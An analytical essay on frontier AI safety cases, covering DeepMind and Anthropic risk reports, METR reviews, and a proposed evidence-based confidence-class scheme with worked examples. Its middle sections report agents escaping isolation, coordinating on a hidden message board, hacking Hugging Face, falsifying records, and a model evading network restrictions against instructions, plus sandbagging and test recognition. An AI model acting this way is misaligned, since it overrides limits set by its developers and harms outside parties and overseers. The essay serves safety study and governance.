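The reviewers worked mainly from DeepMind's public documents. DeepMind clarified its top claim before they began and had a chance to comment on their draft, but they had little other contact with the company. They could not tell which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees might use the model, what the model would have access to or how anyone would oversee it. They also had no list of hazards and no definition of severe harm precise enough to use. DeepMind may have had some of this information and kept it private.

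They also could not tell whether DeepMind used the case to decide on deployment or wrote it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh for an exploratory paper.

DeepMind expected the safety case to hold for immediate successors within four months. The reviewers objected that the company would spend those months improving abilities such as planning, which make a model more useful but could also make it better at scheming. They wanted DeepMind to specify what behaviour would invalidate the case.

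The reviewers nonetheless praised the case's clear structure and thoughtful tests, and DeepMind's decision to make the tests public. They also found the case unusually open about its weaknesses, which gave them more to criticise. Of the 20 defeaters in their list, DeepMind had already identified 10, including the small number of people in its human comparison groups and the possibility that the model had deliberately underperformed. However, DeepMind had not estimated how much risk these doubts left or explained why that risk was acceptable.

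### How Anthropic's judgement changed

In October 2025, Anthropic published the pilot for its series, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They were "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. Because they were not arguing that the risk had fallen to a level set in advance, they called the document a risk report instead of a safety case, and their claim set no upper limit on the risk.

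Since then Anthropic has released much more capable models, and its overall judgement of the risk from misaligned behaviour has become less favourable:

| Date | Models in focus | Overall judgement | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible | Limited abilities and no sign of consistent dangerous goals |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Similar arguments for a more capable model |
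| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Better aligned, but more capable and used more autonomously |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low | Summary first gave "low" by mistake |
| August 2026 | Current models, including an internal one called Model 2 | Low | More uncertainty after security incidents |

None of these phrases has a fixed meaning, as the IPCC's likelihood terms do, and they are easy to get wrong. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected "low" to "very low" in the summary of the document describing the two models, to match a later section. A reader who saw only the original summary would have thought that the company's assessment had already worsened.

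Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk from four threats. It rated sabotage and known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible", automated research "very low", and novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Only the rating for novel weapons states confidence in the estimate separately from the size of the risk. The rating for automated research was the least hedged and had the shortest analysis, at about five pages, compared with about 45 for sabotage.

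Anthropic gave priority to forms of sabotage that could greatly increase the chance of a global catastrophe, for example by half or more. It did not give a figure for how likely such sabotage was, so readers cannot calculate the risk.

By April 2026, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model and its riskiest. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explained that the model was better at getting around restrictions and worked with more autonomy. Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks for Mythos Preview, but judged that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

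Anthropic also gave less weight to one of its older arguments. Earlier Claude models had shown no sign of consistent dangerous goals in public use, which was some reason to expect the same of a similar successor, but the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was unusually large.

The April assessment judged separately whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed, but both judgements drew on tests of the model's ability to act covertly. If Model M had a 1 in 100 chance of making such an attempt each year, and the attempt had a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding, the overall yearly chance would be 1 in 10,000. But if there is a 5% chance that these tests are misleading, in which case each figure is really 1 in 5, the overall chance becomes about 1 in 480, more than 20 times higher.

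### The August change to "low"

The August report covered events up to mid-July. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through Anthropic's argument claim by claim. Anthropic judged the expected harm from known misalignment to be low. It considered unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations very unlikely, and was less confident about unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. Together, these claims supported a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown.

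Mowshowitz agrees with the final rating but finds several of the arguments weak. For instance, he doubts that Anthropic's safeguards would be working as expected if widespread misalignment had gone undetected. Anthropic itself acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert abilities after all.

He also questions how quickly the company would notice a problem. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed past runs after OpenAI's security failures.

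One of Anthropic's safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons had not worked as the company believed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in the company's misuse classifiers, which led it to revise an earlier rating for the worse. According to the same post, Anthropic had also become less sure of its "low" rating for automated research because models were reaching the top scores on its best tests.

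When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the "low" rating for misalignment and again attributed it to increased uncertainty. The change to "low" reflected Anthropic's reduced confidence, without any finding that the models had become more dangerous. But because the rating covers both risk and confidence, readers can't tell from the rating alone which has changed.

### What METR agreed with and disputed

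METR had much better access to Anthropic than the DeepMind reviewers had to Google. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff read the full risk report, an internal critique and sample data from alignment tests. They also interviewed key employees and asked Anthropic to confirm assumptions that the report's argument depended on.

Of the 16 claims METR assessed in the pilot, it agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with two. One of these two claims was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought this might not apply to simple reasoning about misaligned goals, which the model might do "instinctually" without writing anything down. Anthropic's conclusions about the model's behaviour and the reliability of monitoring might therefore be overconfident. METR still considered significant sabotage unlikely, given the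 model's limited abilities.

METR also rejected some individual pieces of evidence. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) suggested a limit on how complex a plan the model could execute. METR replied that a model can be easy to trick and still be capable.

Anthropic revised the pilot in response to comments like these. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. The DeepMind reviewers had no comparable chance to get problems fixed before publishing, which may partly explain why their findings were harsher.

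METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found that several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main concern was that the model might recognise alignment tests and behave better in them. METR also knew of minor misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed.

METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model, so a reviewer reporting on release day might have agreed with the same statement but with less confidence.

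METR's review of the February section on automated research was more critical. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used its model. METR (2026) considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the wording might have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

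METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. METR also prepared a second version of its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), to take account of Anthropic's expected corrections, and still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

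The August report has had less outside scrutiny. As thezvi notes, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

Developers sometimes guard against a risk they cannot confirm. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stronger ASL-3 protections, although it had not established that the model needed them. Under these protections, according to Anthropic's February report, classifiers screen requests and answers in real time, outsiders can earn rewards for finding ways around them, and staff vet users who want an exemption. Other controls protect the model's weights from theft. The weaker ASL-2 protections consist mainly of training the model to avoid harmful answers and giving people ways to report vulnerabilities.

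Anthropic was somewhat uncertain about its judgement of Claude Fable 5.1's biological abilities, so it kept the safeguards it had used for Fable 5. It had shown similar caution in February, when it published a sabotage report for Opus 4.6 that its policy did not yet require.

Under a precautionary rule, a developer that wants to leave out an additional safeguard has to show that there is no danger, whereas normally whoever wants the safeguard has to show that there is one.

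Model M's developer, for example, still saw a 23% chance that M could carry out a certain attack after it failed tests that would miss the ability 30% of the time. If the developer adds safeguards that would stop 90% of such attacks, the chance that M has the ability and a given attempt gets past the safeguards is about 2.3%. Testing alone would lower the chance that M has the ability to about 2.6% if M failed two more rounds of tests, each independent of the others and with the same 30% chance of missing the ability.

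The developer no longer needs to show that M cannot carry out the attack, but it must still show that the safeguards work. Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap shows that a precaution can fail without anyone noticing. A developer that adds safeguards "just in case" may also check them less carefully, because nobody has established that they are needed.

Precautions are easier to accept when they cost little. Classifiers add computing costs and block some harmless requests, but the company can still sell the model. Withholding a model costs much more. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected customers because of its cyber abilities, but this decision was separate from its policy, which did not require it, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary of its findings.

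The August rating was also precautionary, but it had no comparable effect, and lower confidence protects people only if a decision depends on it. Anthropic changed the rating from "very low" to "low" because it was less certain, yet Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, but there could be several reasons, including that it built the model for internal work.

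### Overclaiming in a very small sample

A claim can be too strong for its evidence and still be true. METR thought Anthropic's rating for automated research was one such claim. DeepMind's top claim may also have been true of Gemini 2.5 Pro, although DeepMind's tests covered only part of what it claimed. The classifier gap is a different kind of failure because Anthropic's earlier rating relied on a protection that was partly missing.

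Experience probably won't show whether the ratings were right. Without a bound on the risk, nobody can say what result would contradict "very low". Even with a bound, a year without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the rating was correct.

The outside reviews described here also cover only four arguments: DeepMind's case, Anthropic's pilot, its sabotage report for Opus 4.6 and its February section on automated research. Reviewers found at least one claim that was too strong or poorly supported in each. If these four were independent, random picks from all developers' safety arguments, they would show with 95% confidence only that at least about 47% of such arguments have this fault.

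The safety cases examined here are far from a random sample. Three come from Anthropic, and METR reviewed all three. Anthropic also reused methods and arguments from one report to the next, so a weakness in one may reappear in another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic, but it was METR's own assessment of the risk from agents inside those companies, not a review of safety cases they had written. The sample excludes developers that publish no detailed argument, and their private claims could be better supported than these or much worse.

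## Does a model's stage of development track how well it is understood?

Estimates of a chemical plant's cost usually become more accurate as engineers finish its drawings and the plant becomes better defined. Applying cost engineers' estimate classes to frontier AI makes sense only if developers likewise understand a model better at each later phase. Events in 2026 partly support that assumption. OpenAI learned a great deal about its models from extra tests and real use. But agents that OpenAI was still evaluating broke into another company's systems, and internal use of a different model exposed failures that earlier tests had missed.

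### More evidence about Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyber abilities. A model meets this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI based the statement on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests.

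By 1 September, the company was more certain. In expert-led tests, Astra had found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the threshold, the first model OpenAI had judged to do so.

In 25 days, more evidence turned "cannot rule out" into a definite finding, as a defender of classes would expect. But OpenAI had not released Astra by either date, so a class based only on phase would have stayed the same. The new evidence also meant that OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was safe because it lacked the ability, and had to base its case for release on safeguards and the model's good behaviour.

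Developers can also use what they learn from one model to test the next. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack them in 56% of tests when it ran without the safeguards on its public version, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, although a model could also get this result by recognising that it was being tested.

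### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release carried out most of the break-in. OpenAI was testing models' cyber abilities partly to decide what safeguards they would need on release, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products. The first signs of trouble had appeared about two months earlier, during training.

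| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents on a shared internal service |
| 26 May | An agent gains internet access that OpenAI had not allowed |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brings the shared service down, and the security team opens an incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and agents set up a new message board on it |
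| 10–12 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover the activity and connect it to Hugging Face |

One team at OpenAI had evidence of the danger in late May, when it noticed both the messages and the internet access. But when leaders responded to the July outage and decided whether to resume the tests, they did not know about the message board or realise how much the agents were communicating.

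METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack. Together, agents achieved things none could have achieved alone. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

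Small tests of separate agents could easily have missed this behaviour. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way to contact the others. A trial of 100 agents would miss the problem about 99% of the time. With 30,000 agents, there is about a 95% chance that at least one would find a way. One may be enough, because the others can then use the same channel.

Staged licensing suits nuclear reactors partly because the early stages are less dangerous. A plant under construction contains no nuclear fuel, so its reactor cannot melt down. A frontier model, however, can be dangerous as soon as training gives it the relevant abilities, and testers may weaken its safeguards to find out what it can do. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, protection was weaker when the company knew less about the model. OpenAI's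 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

Outsiders came to understand the incident by getting more time and data. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They returned twice, for six days in all, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set of records after they reported gaps. They didn't learn until the third visit that a word they thought referred to a project phase was an agent's name.

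To analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, the investigators still had to rely heavily on AI tools that they considered often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, while OpenAI put more emphasis on their attempts to look up answers. A large amount of evidence can therefore leave important questions open, and a capable model may corrupt some of that evidence.

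### What internal use exposed

A later phase can also show that earlier confidence was too high. In July 2026, OpenAI reported on limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. During one task, the model had instructions to post its results only to the company's Slack, although the task's public instructions said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its internet access, then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people working on the same challenge had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

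Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions, so their clean records were weak evidence about a model that would keep trying. OpenAI also found that a series of actions could be unacceptable even when each one looked harmless, so safeguards that checked one action at a time could miss the problem.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that examined whole sessions. Then it replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards over the next several weeks.

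OpenAI understood this model much better after the pause than before it, although the model was in limited internal use both times. Learning more also reduced confidence at first and increased it later. In RAND's study of industrial plants, estimates became more accurate on average at each stage. A frontier model's developer may instead find at a later stage that its risk estimate was far too low and needs a wider range.

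OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. While OpenAI was learning from that model's failures in use by its staff, agents built on another model were attacking outside systems during tests.

### When old evidence stops applying

Further training can weaken a model's safety case even if nobody finds a mistake in it. OpenAI's investigation found that unauthorised communication and complex forms of cheating both became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the break-in. Tests of an early version would have underestimated both problems.

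Test results also depend on how the model is run. The agents mainly responsible for the break-in used an extremely large amount of computation for reasoning, and tests that allowed less might not have revealed how far they would go. OpenAI measured some of Astra's cyber abilities with special access meant for security work, so those results do not describe the more restricted version that most customers would use. Tests of the restricted version would underestimate what a customer with special access could do.

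Tests can also stop being informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have encountered the answers in training, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it less likely that memory explained its advantage. But 20 flaws are a small sample, and future models may train on those answers too.

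Suppose Model M's developer is 95% confident in a claim on release day and then updates the model every month. Each update has a 3% chance of making the claim false, and the developer gathers no new evidence. After ten updates, confidence has fallen to about 70%, even though M has been in general release the whole time. The owners of the Nimrod aircraft had a similar problem, because decades of flying did not show that each modification was safe.

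### Decisions that depend on one another

Feakins and colleagues, who object to splitting a safety case by phase, describe how a developer might deal with a model that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Part of this ability comes from the pretraining text, and there is too much of it for the developer to remove the danger completely. Training the model to refuse harmful requests helps, but imperfectly, so the developer adds another safeguard. Each measure has to deal with the risk left by the previous ones and may create a new problem. For instance, training on human feedback can make a model more likely to flatter its users.

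Separate safety cases could hide a mismatch between these measures. Suppose Model M's pretraining team leaves dangerous biology texts in the data because it expects later safeguards to block 99% of harmful requests. The release team thinks the texts were removed and builds safeguards that block only 90%. Each team's case looks reasonable given its own assumption, but out of 1,000 harmful requests, 100 get through instead of 10, and the model can answer them well because it was trained on those texts.

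Early choices also affect what evidence a developer can gather later. Feakins and colleagues mention designs that might improve a model's performance but make its written reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI and METR both relied on written reasoning to reconstruct the Hugging Face incident. If Model M's developer chose a design that made this reasoning harder to follow, the developer might have no comparable evidence after release, however long people used the model.

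Feakins and colleagues also criticise an earlier paper for implying that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest that a more capable and opaque model may depend even more on a well-run organisation. The Hugging Face incident supports this suggestion, since the people responding to the July outage did not know what their colleagues had seen in May.

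### Where does the system end?

Developers have to decide what belongs to a system before they can assess how well they understand it. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that safety engineers draw a boundary around the system, usually including the parts its designer controls, and treat everything else as its environment. The safety case will leave out risks the designer is responsible for if the boundary is too small, and the designer will have to address risks it cannot control if the boundary is too large.

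Engineers usually narrow the problem further by considering only stated operating conditions and intended use, and by excluding deliberate attacks. Long, a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, argues that applying these methods to a highly capable AI system immediately raises difficult scientific problems. Researchers already study these problems in agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they behave. Long therefore considers it unclear how to use established safety engineering for advanced AI, or whether it would work.

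For example, Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, asks whether the agent in the Hugging Face incident was the model's weights, one running copy, the model with its memory and tools, or the whole group of communicating copies. A developer who treats the weights as the agent might retrain the model, while one who treats the group as the agent would also look for ways to stop the copies from communicating.

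The operating conditions were also unstable. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they found ways to end it. The operating conditions of an ordinary valve are easier to define because the valve does not act to change them.

A confidence class would depend on where the developer drew the system's boundary. Thousands of tests without a failure might justify a high confidence class for one copy of Model M working alone, but they would be much weaker evidence about 1,000 copies that could exchange messages.

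### How a defender of staging could reply

A single safety case can cover every stage of development. Feakins and colleagues' example divides controls into development, deployment and post-deployment, but keeps them in one argument. In the British nuclear sequence, each report also builds on earlier ones. At each gate, Model M's reviewers could examine the whole case, including what one team assumed about another's work. They would have a good chance of noticing that the pretraining team expected safeguards to block 99% of harmful requests when the release team had built them to block 90%.

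A defender could also argue that the Hugging Face incident is a reason to make the early phases stricter. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on staff use and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. A class that allowed only weak claims about a little-understood model would have made it harder to justify testing that model with reduced safeguards. OpenAI has since adopted stricter rules for training.

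The long-running model's failures can even count in favour of staging, because OpenAI found them while access was limited and monitored and could pause the model before many people depended on it. This argument is persuasive only when limiting access also limits the harm. At Hugging Face, agents compromised another company's systems even though the public had no access to the main model involved.

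Long's boundary problem is harder to answer. A defender might draw the boundary around everything the developer controls, including all running copies, test computers and shared services. That would have included the message board, which agents set up on a service OpenAI hosted. But a developer must know about a connection before it can assess its risk, and a capable model may find connections its developer has missed. The defender can promise to revise the boundary after each discovery, but that protects people only if the discovery comes before the harm.

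### Evidence should set the class

These replies justify review at each phase, but not raising a model's class just because it has reached a later phase. The class should depend on the evidence, and phase should limit it only when a claim needs evidence that cannot exist yet. This rule would largely avoid Littlewood and Strigini's objection to uniform limits.

The class should also be able to fall. After further training, a new tool or wider access, Model M's developer would have to show that the old evidence still applied or accept a lower class. A low class should limit what the developer may do, even during tests, as well as what it may claim. Just as a Class 5 cost estimate justifies only limited spending, weak evidence about Model M might justify a small, closely monitored test but not running thousands of copies with reduced safeguards.

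Two claims about the same model could belong in different classes. Suppose a developer has deployed Model M only internally and claims that it is unlikely to sabotage the company's work. A year of closely monitored use, with many copies working together, might be strong evidence for that claim, and the public's lack of access would be no reason to limit it. The developer also claims that the public will not get past M's safeguards. Months of attempts by hired testers provide some evidence for this, but members of the public may have skills and motives that the testers lack, so this claim should stay in a lower class until a limited release has provided better evidence.

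## What would confidence classes for frontier AI look like?

If evidence is to determine the class of a safety claim, someone has to specify what evidence each class requires and what a developer in that class may say and do. As of early December 2026, no such specification appears to exist for frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists deployment decisions among the field's unsolved problems. Several recent papers contain parts of a scheme, though, and these can be combined with rules from other safety fields to illustrate one.

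### The nearest published schemes

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, comes closest to confidence classes for frontier AI, with a "claims ladder" for tests in which a model produces no harmful output. The claims a developer may make depend on the number of test prompts and on how rare the harm is.

The ladder compares two possibilities, that the model causes harm at a given rate or at half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, then 138 clean prompts double the odds in favour of the lower one, and 458 raise them tenfold. If the higher rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenfold increase takes about 46,000 prompts. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so a developer who uses it to test for a harm that rare may state only an upper limit on the rate.

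Improving a test can strengthen the evidence more than lengthening it. Suppose a team of expert attackers succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the team fails once, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. An ordinary set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to raise the odds as much for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But the developer can know the 90% figure only by trying the attack on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models and almost never publish the result.

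Kaur's ladder covers one kind of evidence. It doesn't account for the development phase or specify what a developer may do next.

AI research in other fields already limits claims according to the evidence behind them. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a platform on which AI agents analyse brain scans. After a first positive test, the agents may report only an "exploratory signal". They may claim more once the result survives changes of method and checks for trivial errors. They may not call it externally validated without support from an outside dataset, however strong the effect looks.

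*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists the material outsiders need to evaluate each of five types of safety claim. Brundage and colleagues give sample conclusions for each of their audit levels. At the lowest level, an auditor might report finding no evidence of a dangerous ability during three weeks of testing. At the next level, the auditor might confirm that the company's test results are reproducible and that the company followed its release procedure. Neither proposal sets a numerical limit or mentions development phases.

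### A safety case too immature for a confidence figure

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, from August 2026, shows what can happen when people with an early safety case decline to quantify their confidence. In its example, RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people, wants to use an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write product software.

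The case's top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The team divided this allowance equally between harm that involves human malice and harm that does not. It then divided the allowance for harm without human malice equally between mistakes and scheming, so the limit for scheming is 1 in 40,000.

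These figures are less precise than they look, because the team had not derived the original 1 in 10,000 from anything, a gap it listed as one of 18 defeaters. With most of the evidence for the new controls still missing, the team did not estimate confidence.

Instead, it changed the decision from whether RobotCorp should deploy the agent to whether, at a project gate, the company should pay for more controls and evidence so that it could consider deployment later. A weak safety case can support that decision, just as a Class 5 cost estimate can support further design work, because a mistake would mostly cost money.

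The case's claim about code checking applies only to one combination of model version, permissions and supporting software. If RobotCorp changes any of these, the claim lapses. The agent may still propose code, but it may not add any to the product until it has passed the checks again.

### An illustrative class table

The table below is an illustration that nobody has tested or adopted, and every number in it is invented. The classes have letters instead of numbers so that nobody averages them.

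| Class | Evidence required | Form of claim allowed | Minimum doubt | Most the developer may do | What ends the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Results from smaller or earlier models, and a written test plan | No number | 100% | Small tests behind barriers that do not rely on the model's good behaviour | A set increase in training, or any breach of a barrier |
| D | The developer's own tests of this version, with exact counts and proof that the tests can detect the danger | An order of magnitude, rounded towards higher risk | 20% | Monitored use by a limited group of staff | A new version, tool or permission, or an unexplained incident |
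| C | Tests repeated by a separate team, records of real use, and an answer to every serious defeater | An interval, with decisions based on its worse end | 10% | Release to selected customers | As for D, or six months without a review |
| B | Outside auditors who choose what to examine, and records from a limited release if the claim concerns the public | A bound, with stated confidence of up to 95% | 5% | General release | As for C, or a much larger or different group of users |
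| A | A long record of similar claims that people have checked against outcomes | A bound, with stated confidence of up to 99% | 1% | Uses in which a failure would be very hard to reverse | As for B, or a record showing that such claims fail more than 1% of the time |

Each class also requires the evidence of the classes below it, and one model may have claims in several classes.

The minimum doubt is the lowest probability that a board may assign to the argument being wrong, even if the developer is more confident. In Class E it is 100%, so the board gives the model's own safeguards no credit. No frontier model could reach Class A today, because developers have made too few claims that anyone could later score. An ordinary engineering measure, such as disconnecting a computer from every network, might reach it.

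Even Class D would change current practice. Kaur looked at nine public disclosures by frontier developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and tests. Class B would be expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an audit at their second level would cost $1 million or more, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 at the first.

A developer in Class D might prefer to claim that its model is at least as safe as the previous one on a set of misuse tests. Lee and colleagues suggest comparisons like this when nobody can quantify safety in absolute terms. The table would allow such a claim, but a board could compare it with a numerical limit only if it had a figure for the previous model.

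The last column has some precedent. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its reports to European regulators if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

### Model M at each gate

Model M's developer still wants to keep the yearly chance of a severe incident below 1 in 1,000. Its board applies this limit at every gate, because a regional blackout would be just as bad if the attack came from a test during training.

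For an incident to happen, someone misusing M, or M itself, must make a serious attempt that gets past M's safeguards. The attempt must then get past separate barriers, such as a network filter. Let y be the claimed yearly chance that an attempt beats the safeguards, x the doubt about that claim, and z the chance that the barriers fail. If the board assumes that the safeguards stop nothing when the claim is false, the overall yearly chance is at most:

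(x + y − xy) × z

The first part is the doubt formula of Bloomfield and colleagues. The barriers have classes too. If we assume for simplicity that a barrier fails exactly when the argument for it is wrong, a Class B barrier has a 5% chance of failing. If two barriers fail independently, the board can multiply their chances of failure to get the chance that both fail.

All the figures in the next table are illustrative.

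| Step | Class | Strongest claim allowed about M's safeguards | Chance that safeguards fail, with doubt | Chance that barriers fail | Highest overall yearly chance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test during training | E | No number | 100% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | Go ahead |
| Large test during training | E | No number | 100% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | Refuse |
| Internal deployment | D | About 1 in 10 a year | 28% | 1 in 400 | 1 in 1,400 | Go ahead with a small group |
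| Limited release | C | Between 1 in 1,200 and 1 in 40 a year | 12% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,600 | Go ahead |
| Limited release with new tools | D | About 1 in 10 a year | 28% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 710 | Refuse |
| General release with one barrier | B | Below 1 in 100 a year, with 95% confidence | 6% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 340 | Refuse |
| General release with two barriers | B | Below 1 in 100 a year, with 95% confidence | 6% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 3,400 | Go ahead |

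**Training.** The developer knows little about M, so only the barriers count. In the small test, M runs on computers with no outside connection (Class A) inside a guarded research system (Class B). The chance that both barriers fail is 1% × 5%, or 1 in 2,000. The large test needs thousands of copies and a shared service with an internet connection. That removes the Class A barrier and raises the chance of failure a hundredfold, to 5%, although nobody has learned anything new about M.

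**Internal deployment.** Testers make 300 independent simulated attempts to get past the safeguards, and all fail. By the rule of three, at most about 1 attempt in 100 should succeed. The developer expects no more than two serious attempts a year from a small group of staff, so the yearly chance of a successful attempt is 1 in 50. Class D allows only order-of-magnitude claims, so the developer must round this up to 1 in 10. Counting a further 20% doubt as failure raises the chance that the safeguards fail to 28%. A network filter and an independent monitor, both Class B, reduce the overall chance of failure to about 1 in 1,400.

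What counts as one attempt matters a great deal. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, has made one attempt. A developer who counted messages instead could reach 300 attempts with three such experts.

**Limited release.** A separate team now repeats the work, bringing the total to 3,000 attempts, and two succeed. The 95% interval for the chance that a single attempt succeeds runs from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 415. With ten serious attempts a year, the chance of at least one success in a year is between about 1 in 1,200 and 1 in 40. The board uses the worse end and adds Class C's 10% doubt. The developer's network filter doesn't cover customers' systems, so the barriers are now the monitor (Class B) and the vetting of customers (Class C). The release can go ahead. If the developer fixes the two weaknesses first, the new version will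 need new tests.

**New tools.** Three months later, the developer wants to let M run commands on customers' networks. The old tests don't show how M would use this access, so the claim for the new configuration falls to Class D. The developer makes 300 new attempts, and again none succeeds. At ten real attempts a year, this result supports a yearly chance of success of 1 in 10. With 20% doubt, the overall figure is about 1 in 710, which is over the limit.

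Customers keep the old version, and a small group of staff tries the new one behind the stronger internal barriers. OpenAI similarly pulled back in July, when it paused staff access to its long-running model. M's new configuration returns to Class C once a separate team has repeated the tests and records from the staff trial show how M uses the tools in real work.

**General release.** The developer expects 100 serious attempts a year from the public. Testers have now made 46,000 independent attempts on the current version without success, and outside auditors have checked a sample. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6, so the upper limit on the chance of a success is 4.6 in 46,000, or 1 in 10,000, for each attempt and 1 in 100 for the year. Class B allows five percentage points of doubt. Using 99% confidence here takes up one of them and leaves about four for mistakes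 in the argument, such as unrealistic tests.

The claim about the safeguards is the strongest so far, but the first request fails because the developer cannot vet the whole public, which leaves the monitor as the only barrier. The developer then adds a Class C barrier that restricts outgoing connections for anyone it hasn't vetted, and the overall chance falls to about 1 in 3,400.

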